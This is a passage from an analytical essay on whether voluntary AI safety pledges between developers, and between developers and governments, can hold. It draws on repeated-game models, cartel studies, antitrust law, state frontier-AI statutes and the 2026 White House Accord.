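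Linking can also destroy an arrangement that would have survived alone. If T rises to 18, the total gain of 15.2 exceeds the total loss, and the exchange of warnings ends together with the pacing pledge. A false alarm about pacing could also end both. Developers would therefore do better to link a safety pledge to ordinary commercial dealings than to warnings of catastrophe.

There is some evidence that such links restrain competitors. Evans and Kessides, in *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (1994), found that US airlines charged higher fares on routes where the competing carriers also met on many other routes. AI companies have similar ties. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic. A threat to cut off that supply would be more serious than a public rebuke. But supply contracts limit what Google could do, and a regulator might see the threat as an attempt to crush a competitor.

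### Staff, customers and investors

People outside the pledge can add to the harm a developer suffers for breaking it, without giving up cooperation with anyone. Researchers are scarce, and those who leave a company often join a rival. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of very capable systems. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. After his resignation, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

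This is perhaps the closest thing in the public record to punishment of an AI developer for breaking a pledge, and it was mild. OpenAI dissolved the team instead of restoring its computing power. In October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion, nearly twice as much as at the start of the year. Its rivals gained a few researchers but announced no retaliation.

Staff showed much greater power in 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave during Altman's brief dismissal and helped restore him as chief executive. They were not enforcing a safety promise, however. Many also held shares that a collapse would have made worthless, so there is reason to doubt that employees would do the same for a pledge that lowered the company's value.

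Opinion among staff may have changed since. In July 2026 some senior executives joined employees in signing *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). One signatory at OpenAI, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", Axios reported. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Signing did not commit anyone to resign from a company that refused to slow down, so it is better evidence of the signatories' beliefs than of what a company would lose by breaching a pledge.

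Customers have done less to punish breaches. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed safety information. Gemini continued to gain users. Buyers compare models on capability and price, and a late safety report doesn't change either. When subscribers sued AI developers in September 2026, they were objecting to a slowdown, not a broken promise.

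No developer appears to have publicly resumed racing or stopped sharing safety information with a rival in response to a broken pledge. Threats of retaliation may be empty. It may also be that most pledges have been too vague for anyone to identify a breach, or that developers were already racing and so could not retaliate by resuming.

### A model in which punishment works

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which sanctions do have an effect. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer plays Safe, which slightly reduces its payoff and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which leaves its payoff unchanged and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). A developer that wins by playing Unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p. The developers do not plan ahead,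 but tend to copy others who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random.

When the prize is much larger than all other payoffs, a pair of developers is better off playing Safe if (1 − p)s < 1. But imitation alone leads the population to safety only if 3(1 − p)s < 1. With s at 1.5, the first condition holds when the risk is above about 33 per cent, and the second when it is above about 78 per cent. Between these levels, developers race even though they would be better off collectively if they played Safe. Below 33 per cent, speed is worth the risk for the developers, and Han and colleagues treat it as socially desirable too.

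In the extended model, each developer can offer to commit to Safe before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is sanctioned by its partner or by an institution. When partners impose the sanctions, a developer has five possible strategies. It can decline to commit and either race openly or play Safe anyway. Or it can commit and then cheat, keep its word without punishing a partner that cheats, or keep its word and punish a partner that cheats.

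Open racers took over at low risk, and developers that punished cheats took over in the lower part of the conflict range. At higher risks, most developers played Safe without committing. Punishing everyone who raced, including those who had promised nothing, also suppressed racing at low risk, where racing is useful in the model. Voluntary commitments avoided suppressing this useful racing. Refusing to commit gave a developer no advantage over the punishers, because the punishers raced against anyone who refused.

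This favourable result depends on how much the sanction slows the cheat and the punisher. In the main case, punishing cuts the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher's by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. The punisher is then faster and can expect to win the prize, so it has good reason to punish. If punishing slows the punisher by 1 instead, it stops, and cheats can survive in the population. Sanctions by an institution have much the same effect as in the main case, but the results in the conflict range are weaker if they slow the cheat by only 0.5, to the speed of a safe developer.

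No AI developer can slow a rival's research by two thirds, though a government or a chip supplier possibly could. Han and colleagues describe the commitments as binding and mention legal contracts as a way to secure compliance, and in their model breaches are always discovered. They also suggest damaging the public reputation of a developer that breaks its commitment, but nothing that happened to OpenAI in 2024 or Google in 2025 came close to the loss of speed that the model assumes. The model is therefore better evidence of what a pledge could achieve with a strong enforcer than of whether developers can enforce one themselves.

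### Release clauses as announced triggers

The successful punishers in this model keep their word only with partners that have made the same promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written some version of that condition into their safety policies:

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: to develop further only models rated "high" risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: requirements may loosen if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
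| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption of the policy may depend on what other developers adopt |
| Anthropic | September 2023: to pause training if safety measures fall behind | October 2024: safeguards may fall if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: no general promise to pause alone |

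When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

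In 2026, Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. Later that year, in an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify.

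A release clause resembles a trigger strategy announced in advance. On a favourable reading, this makes the promise more credible. Few rivals would believe that a company would hold back while others overtook it, but they may believe that it will hold back as long as they do. The clause also limits what a developer loses by complying alone. If quick release from the pledge raises S in the running example from 0 to 0.5, the discount factor needed for cooperation to be risk dominant falls from 0.6 to about 0.56. A developer that sees even odds of its rival complying would then be somewhat more willing to start cooperating.

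The clause can also be read less favourably, as an exit. The developer decides whether the condition has been met, and the word "may" lets it use the clause only when convenient. An outsider that never promised anything can also trigger the clause. Suppose a developer watches five rivals, each with a 3 per cent chance per quarter of doing something that looks like an unsafe release. The chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent a quarter, and on average the developer would have grounds to use the clause in less than two years. If two developers have such clauses, one false alarm can release both, because once the first loosens its safeguards, the second has a genuine reason to follow.

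These clauses are weak threats. A developer that lowers its own safeguards may release a product sooner and take some business from the rival, but it mainly adds to the danger that both face. The clauses make more sense as insurance against being the only one to comply, and OpenAI did not present its clause as a punishment. The steps OpenAI promised to take before using its clause would reduce the risk of a false alarm, and having an outsider judge whether a rival had crossed the line would reduce it further.

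Anthropic's offer to pause has the opposite structure, since it takes effect when other developers behave well. This protects Anthropic from pausing alone, but if every developer waits for verified restraint by the others, none will pause. Fudenberg and Koh analysed this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. When Anthropic listed nine months after retreating from its unilateral promise, investors seem not to have held the retreat against it.

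### How long cartels last

Cartel members also rely on promises that no court will enforce, and they have left a much longer record than AI developers. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed decades of research on cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and others lasted more than a decade.

The cartels struggled more with new competitors and with adjusting their agreements when conditions changed than with cheating, which was not the main reason they ended. Nearly all of them had trouble bargaining over who should get what, which ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes. The cartels that survived often had an organization that could monitor members and renegotiate shares.

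Cartels that last five years on average have a 5 per cent chance of ending in each quarter. The running example uses 15 per cent, which gives an average life of 20 months. With 5 per cent instead, the effective discount factor would be about 0.93. A pledge among AI developers would probably not last as long as a cartel, because most cartels formed in industries where products changed slowly and no member could hope to win the market permanently by cheating once.

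Levenstein and Suslow's follow-up, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), is a statistical study of 81 international cartels that the American or European authorities had caught. The cartels lasted about eight years on average, and most ended because the authorities intervened. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may have caused some of these failures, or it may have been more common in cartels that were already failing. The sample also excludes cartels that escaped detection.

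Even so, the finding supports repairing an agreement over punishing every suspected breach. For AI developers, repair might mean a term that lets a follower catch up after a rival's breakthrough, or a payment to the developer that gives up the most by pacing. Antitrust law treats such arrangements most strictly.

### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, *per se*, meaning without considering the justification. A promise by several developers not to build or release better models for a year looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

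Felstead's article on pausing compares several versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a failed test of one developer's model leads others to pause work on similar ones. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because they have no agreement. A formal pact could be ruled illegal per se. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still suppresses another's output. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists.

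A developer could reply that the pause prevents a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable defence in 1978, when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead allows that courts might treat AI differently, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation, triple damages, and action by state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government cannot restrain.

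The prospect of such a case weakens a pledge before any court rules. In the running example, if expected legal costs are 0.5 a quarter while the developers cooperate, C falls from 3 to 2.5. The temptation rises to 2.5, the later loss falls to 7.3, and the threshold for the discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

Side payments are especially risky under antitrust law. In the earlier example, one developer would pay a competitor 0.5 a quarter to hold back its product. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker's payment to keep a cheaper rival off the market can violate antitrust law even when it settles a patent dispute. Giving a competitor computing power or technical knowledge for the same purpose could raise the same objection. Felstead noted that even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it might have become unlawful once the two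 companies agreed on terms.

Private talks carry a further risk, because the Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess. If prosecutors treated a secret agreement between developers as a crime, each developer would have a new reason to report the others.

### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

Talking in public also carries antitrust risk. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. The suit came six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and after his rivals had replied. The plaintiffs argue that a subscription is worth less when progress is slower than competition would produce, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026).

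*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. If a court agreed, the public statements that give developers confidence in one another would also be the evidence against them. A release clause would be risky too, because it tells competitors the terms on which a company will hold back.

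In the essay, Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite the request as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. A developer may therefore make its own position worse by asking whether cooperation is lawful. Anthropic had been asking for guidance on what the law permits since 2024, according to a submission that Felstead quotes.

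The government's first response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as an attempt to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

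Critics of the companies shared the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The concern applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a common speed limit preserves the leader's advantage.

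The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust specialists, nearly all of whom opposed an exemption by Congress. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over an exemption.

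Antitrust law leaves companies more room to share information than to agree to slow down. A 2015 cybersecurity law already exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Another statute applies the rule of reason to joint research by competitors and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. By June 2026, the two agencies had opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

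Guidance would reduce the uncertainty but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

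## Pledges to governments and the effect of law

Congress has not ordered developers to stop at any level of capability, and much of what governments get from developers still depends on promises. Unlike a rival developer, a government can hold back a regulation, award a contract, or give a company access to officials and secret information. In return, the developer supplies safety work, such as extra testing or an early look at its models. Either side can take what the other offers and then break its promise.

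### An exchange with two temptations

Suppose a developer spends c = 2 a quarter on safety work it would otherwise skip, and gains b = 4 a quarter from the government's restraint. The government gains v = 4 from the safety work and loses k = 2 from its restraint, perhaps because officials give up a popular law. All four figures are relative to what each side would have if the exchange ended.

The developer can skip a quarter's work before officials notice. It saves c but loses b − c in every later quarter. The government can accept a quarter's work and regulate anyway, which gains it k and costs it v − k in every later quarter. Each keeps its word if

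Developer: c ≤ [δ_D / (1 − δ_D)] × (b − c)

Government: k ≤ [δ_G / (1 − δ_G)] × (v − k)

With both discount factors at 0.83, each side would gain 2 by cheating and lose 9.8 later, as in the running example. If stricter testing raises the developer's cost to 3.6 without being worth more to the government, the developer's condition fails. A contract worth another 0.8 a quarter repairs it:

| | Developer's gain now | Developer's later loss | Government's gain now | Government's later loss |
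|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Safety work costs 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| The same, with a contract worth 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 |

Antitrust law makes a payment like this legally risky between rivals, but a government can pay a company by becoming its customer. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Contracts on this scale could fund a lot of safety work, but only if companies would lose them for neglecting that work.

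Officials can also reward participants by making regulation more convenient for them. Innes and Sam (2008) describe two voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the earlier one, the agency told companies that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. The later one, Performance Track, let participants report less often and gave them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits.

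After an election, both sides know when a new president will take office and could end the exchange. In the base case, the exchange survives the last quarter before that date if the chance of the successor dropping it is below about 80 per cent and conditions return to normal afterwards. This assumes that the outgoing officials care what happens after they leave, because officials who care only about their own term would lose nothing by breaking the exchange in that quarter.

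### How much the threat of a law can buy

Often the most valuable thing a government can offer in return for a pledge is not to pass a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that bargains with a polluter. If the two fail to agree, a legislature imposes a requirement with probability p. The same work costs the polluter less when it is voluntary than when a law requires it, because the polluter chooses its own methods.

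An invented example shows how p, the probability that the law passes, determines what a developer offers. Suppose x units of safety work cost the developer 0.1x² if it volunteers and 0.125x² under the law. The law would require 10 units, at a cost of 12.5, so the developer will volunteer any amount that costs no more than 12.5p. The public gains 2.5 from each unit, and the government accepts any offer that leaves society, including the developer, at least as well off as waiting for the legislature would.

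| Chance of a law | Least the government accepts | Most the developer offers | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

A government can get more than a third of what a law would require even when the law has only a one-in-ten chance of passing. But the two sides may settle anywhere between the lowest and highest amounts they would both accept, depending on who bargains better. If the law has an even chance of passing, a government in a weak bargaining position gets 2.8 units, when it could have expected 5 by waiting, and one in a strong position gets 7.9. Segerson and Miceli therefore conclude that voluntary agreements can be either good or bad for the environment.

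Their bargain ends when the parties agree, whereas an AI pledge has to last. The threat of a law must therefore continue after the pledge is made, and it must depend on whether the developer keeps the pledge. If a breach raises the chance of a law from 10 to 40 per cent, the developer loses 3.75 on average by breaching. If the chance is 40 per cent either way, the threat doesn't deter a breach, however much the developer fears the law.

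The threat of a law also applies to a whole industry, so each company would like the others to do the work that prevents it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) studies firms that can avoid an emissions tax by meeting a joint target. It finds that some firms still have reason to take part even though the rest benefit without contributing.

With the costs above, suppose six developers can prevent a law by supplying 30 units in total. If they fail, the law has even odds of passing, so each expects to lose 6.25. Four developers can prevent it by supplying 7.5 units each, at a cost of about 5.6 each. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each have to supply 10 units at a cost of 10. That is more than the 6.25 each expects to lose without the effort, so they would give up too.

 

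The other two developers do nothing and still avoid the law. If the law were certain, three developers would do all the work. If the chance of the law were 25 per cent, all six would have to take part, and below 20 per cent, no group would do the work.

### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

In October 1989, the American chemical industry tried to restore its reputation with a joint promise called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

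The practices prescribed activities, not results. A member had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. Each member graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for poor performance.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the promise changed what members did. They used emissions reports, which American plants have had to file since 1987, for 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with plants of similar size in the same line of business. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants.

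Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and in the main regressions they improved more slowly. This difference in improvement lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and its progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them seem more polluting at the start.

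King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one detailed study credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison fits Segerson and Miceli's theory, but nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so it can't isolate the effect of the threat.

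### When a law undermines a pledge

The chemical study was possible only because a law forced plants to disclose their emissions. Such laws can make a pledge easier to keep, but other laws can destroy one. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed how both can happen between an employer and a worker. The employer pays the worker partly by a formula a court can enforce and partly through a bonus based on its own judgement. If the employer cheats on the bonus, the worker stops trusting it, but the two can still use the formula. The better the formula, the less the employer loses by cheating. If the formula is good enough, the worker can't believe any promise of a bonus, even one that would have left both better off.

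The same thing can happen to the two developers in the running example when a law changes their payoffs:

| | C | T | P | Gain from a breach | Later loss | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 9.8 | Yes |
| A law makes an open race much less damaging | 3 | 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | No |
| The same law also fines a breach | 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A law makes cooperation more valuable | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.8 | Yes |

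In the second row, each developer gets 2.7 a quarter under the law. This is far better than an unregulated race but worse than the 3 each got under the pledge, which collapsed because of the law. The public might still prefer the law, since it also binds developers that never signed a pledge.

The last row shows the opposite result. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy explain in their 1993 working paper that more accurate measures can make the continuing relationship more valuable, which reduces the employer's incentive to cheat. Standard incident reports could have the same effect among AI developers by making shared warnings more useful.

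Governments face the same temptation as the employer, because once officials have a good statute, they lose less if an informal exchange breaks down. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended them to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### What the new rules let a court check

Three American states now regulate frontier developers directly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main duties. The European Union combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply.

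| Rule | What it makes verifiable | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whether a large developer has published a safety framework, follows it, and reports critical incidents within 15 days | How strict the framework is |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether it has published a framework and reports incidents within 72 hours | The same |
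| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Whether an independent auditor has examined it each year, starting in 2028 | Much of the standard the auditor applies |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Whether a signatory has given the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each of its riskiest models, and prompt notice of serious incidents | Which risks it treats as acceptable, subject to the office's review |

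California's law makes the policies that developers write for themselves partly enforceable. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. But the developer still drafts the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A developer that uses a release clause in its framework is still complying. The law also gives developers with cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

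A $1 million fine means little to a company worth more than $1 trillion, so the state laws are more likely to work by producing an official finding that staff, customers and other governments can act on. European fines are larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

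Most of these rules make developers' conduct visible but don't make an open race much safer, so they are closer to the last row of the payoff table than to the second. They help officials more than they help rivals. California's incident reports, for example, go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. None of the four rules limits how fast a developer may advance.

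Some developers want stronger laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported all three state laws because disclosure was the right policy while the risks were unclear. He now proposes compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed. Under such a law, Anthropic would not have to fear being careful alone. The law would also suit a company that already does much of the required testing, so officials would need to ensure that the rules did not simply protect the companies that helped design them.

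### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred a pledge over legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes its principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

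Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
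- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. All of these duties fall on the companies. The Accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

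For Segerson and Miceli's mechanism to work, the companies would have to believe that a breach makes a law more likely. Nobody has said which breach would lead to a law, and the signs conflict on whether any would. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also found a division between the signatories and the government, with Amodei calling the Accord only "a start" and Trump's adviser David Sacks treating the matter as settled.

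The Accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment | What a rival could easily see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company announces it |
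| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Little |

Dates make some breaches obvious, since a company that has announced no plan by January has missed the first deadline. But as in Responsible Care, the commitments concern activities, not results, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

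Gan argues that even full compliance would not slow the race, because the Accord leaves each laboratory free to choose how much computing power it spends on making models more capable. Audits might push laboratories to do more safety work. In Gan's model, they respond to greater safety by racing harder:

| Computing power every laboratory must spend on safety | Spent on capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
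|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Turning the Accord into law would not change this, because it would still not regulate speed.

The offset in the last row may be too large. A laboratory that uses 25 per cent of its computing power for safety and 75 per cent for research has none left to serve customers. Gan's laboratories can accept this because revenue does not enter their payoffs, but a real company needs that money. The model also does not measure how well audits and board committees work. It still shows a gap in the Accord, since a signatory could meet all five deadlines while racing at full speed.

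### Testing before release

Older agreements let governments examine new models before the public gets them, which the Accord does not. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Neither institute could compel a company to take part.

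This exchange has a good chance of enforcing itself. The institutes can draw on government expertise about weapons and cyberattacks that a company would struggle to hire, and the company provides a model that the institutes could not build. Officials know at once if a company stops giving them access, and a company learns quickly whether the testers are useful and keep its secrets. The remaining difficulty is that after a bad result, the institutes can advise a company to delay a model but cannot force it to.

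In June 2026 Trump created a broader voluntary process by executive order. Participating developers submit frontier models to federal agencies 30 days before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If a model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of its lead. The developer loses much less of that lead if the review overlaps with its own final tests or if rivals wait as well.

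Developers may be unable to tell whether their rivals are waiting. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organizations asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, objecting to a confidential process that gave the government priority access (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Officials have a reasonable case for keeping test results secret, since the results may describe how to misuse a model, but that reason does not apply to the rules of the process or the names of the companies that follow it.

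### The state as a partner

A developer that deals with a government also has to judge whether the government will keep its commitments. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A developer that had relied on the order to hold its rivals to the same duty could no longer do so.

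There is a good democratic reason for such reversals. Voters who elect a president partly to remove rules could reasonably complain if the rules stayed because of an understanding between companies and the previous administration. But some arrangements outlast the government that made them. The American testing institute got a new name and a narrower focus in 2025, but it continued to work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

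One level of government can also undo another's threat to regulate. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation* (2025) reports that Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds over their AI laws. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah legislators a one-line memo opposing a bill on large AI developers, according to Teo's *White House AI Policy Update*. The administration has also proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026)).

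The government argues that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and a single national standard could well be clearer. But until Congress passes one, weakening the states mainly lowers the chance of any law. In the example based on Segerson and Miceli, when that chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the most a developer would volunteer falls from 7.9 units to 3.5.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder case because each side could believe the other was unreasonable. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) contrasted this response with the administration's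 general commitment to deregulation.

The government argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. It also argues that a company that can alter its models might change or withhold them during a conflict. Anthropic argues that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and that the government used a security power to punish the company for its views.

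Courts have accepted parts of both sides' arguments. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

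The restrictions concerned how a customer used the models, not how carefully Anthropic developed them, so the government was not punishing a company for testing too much. Other developers could still conclude that they may lose public contracts if they insist on a safety limit. In the two-sided exchange, that lowers b for the companies that take their limits most seriously.

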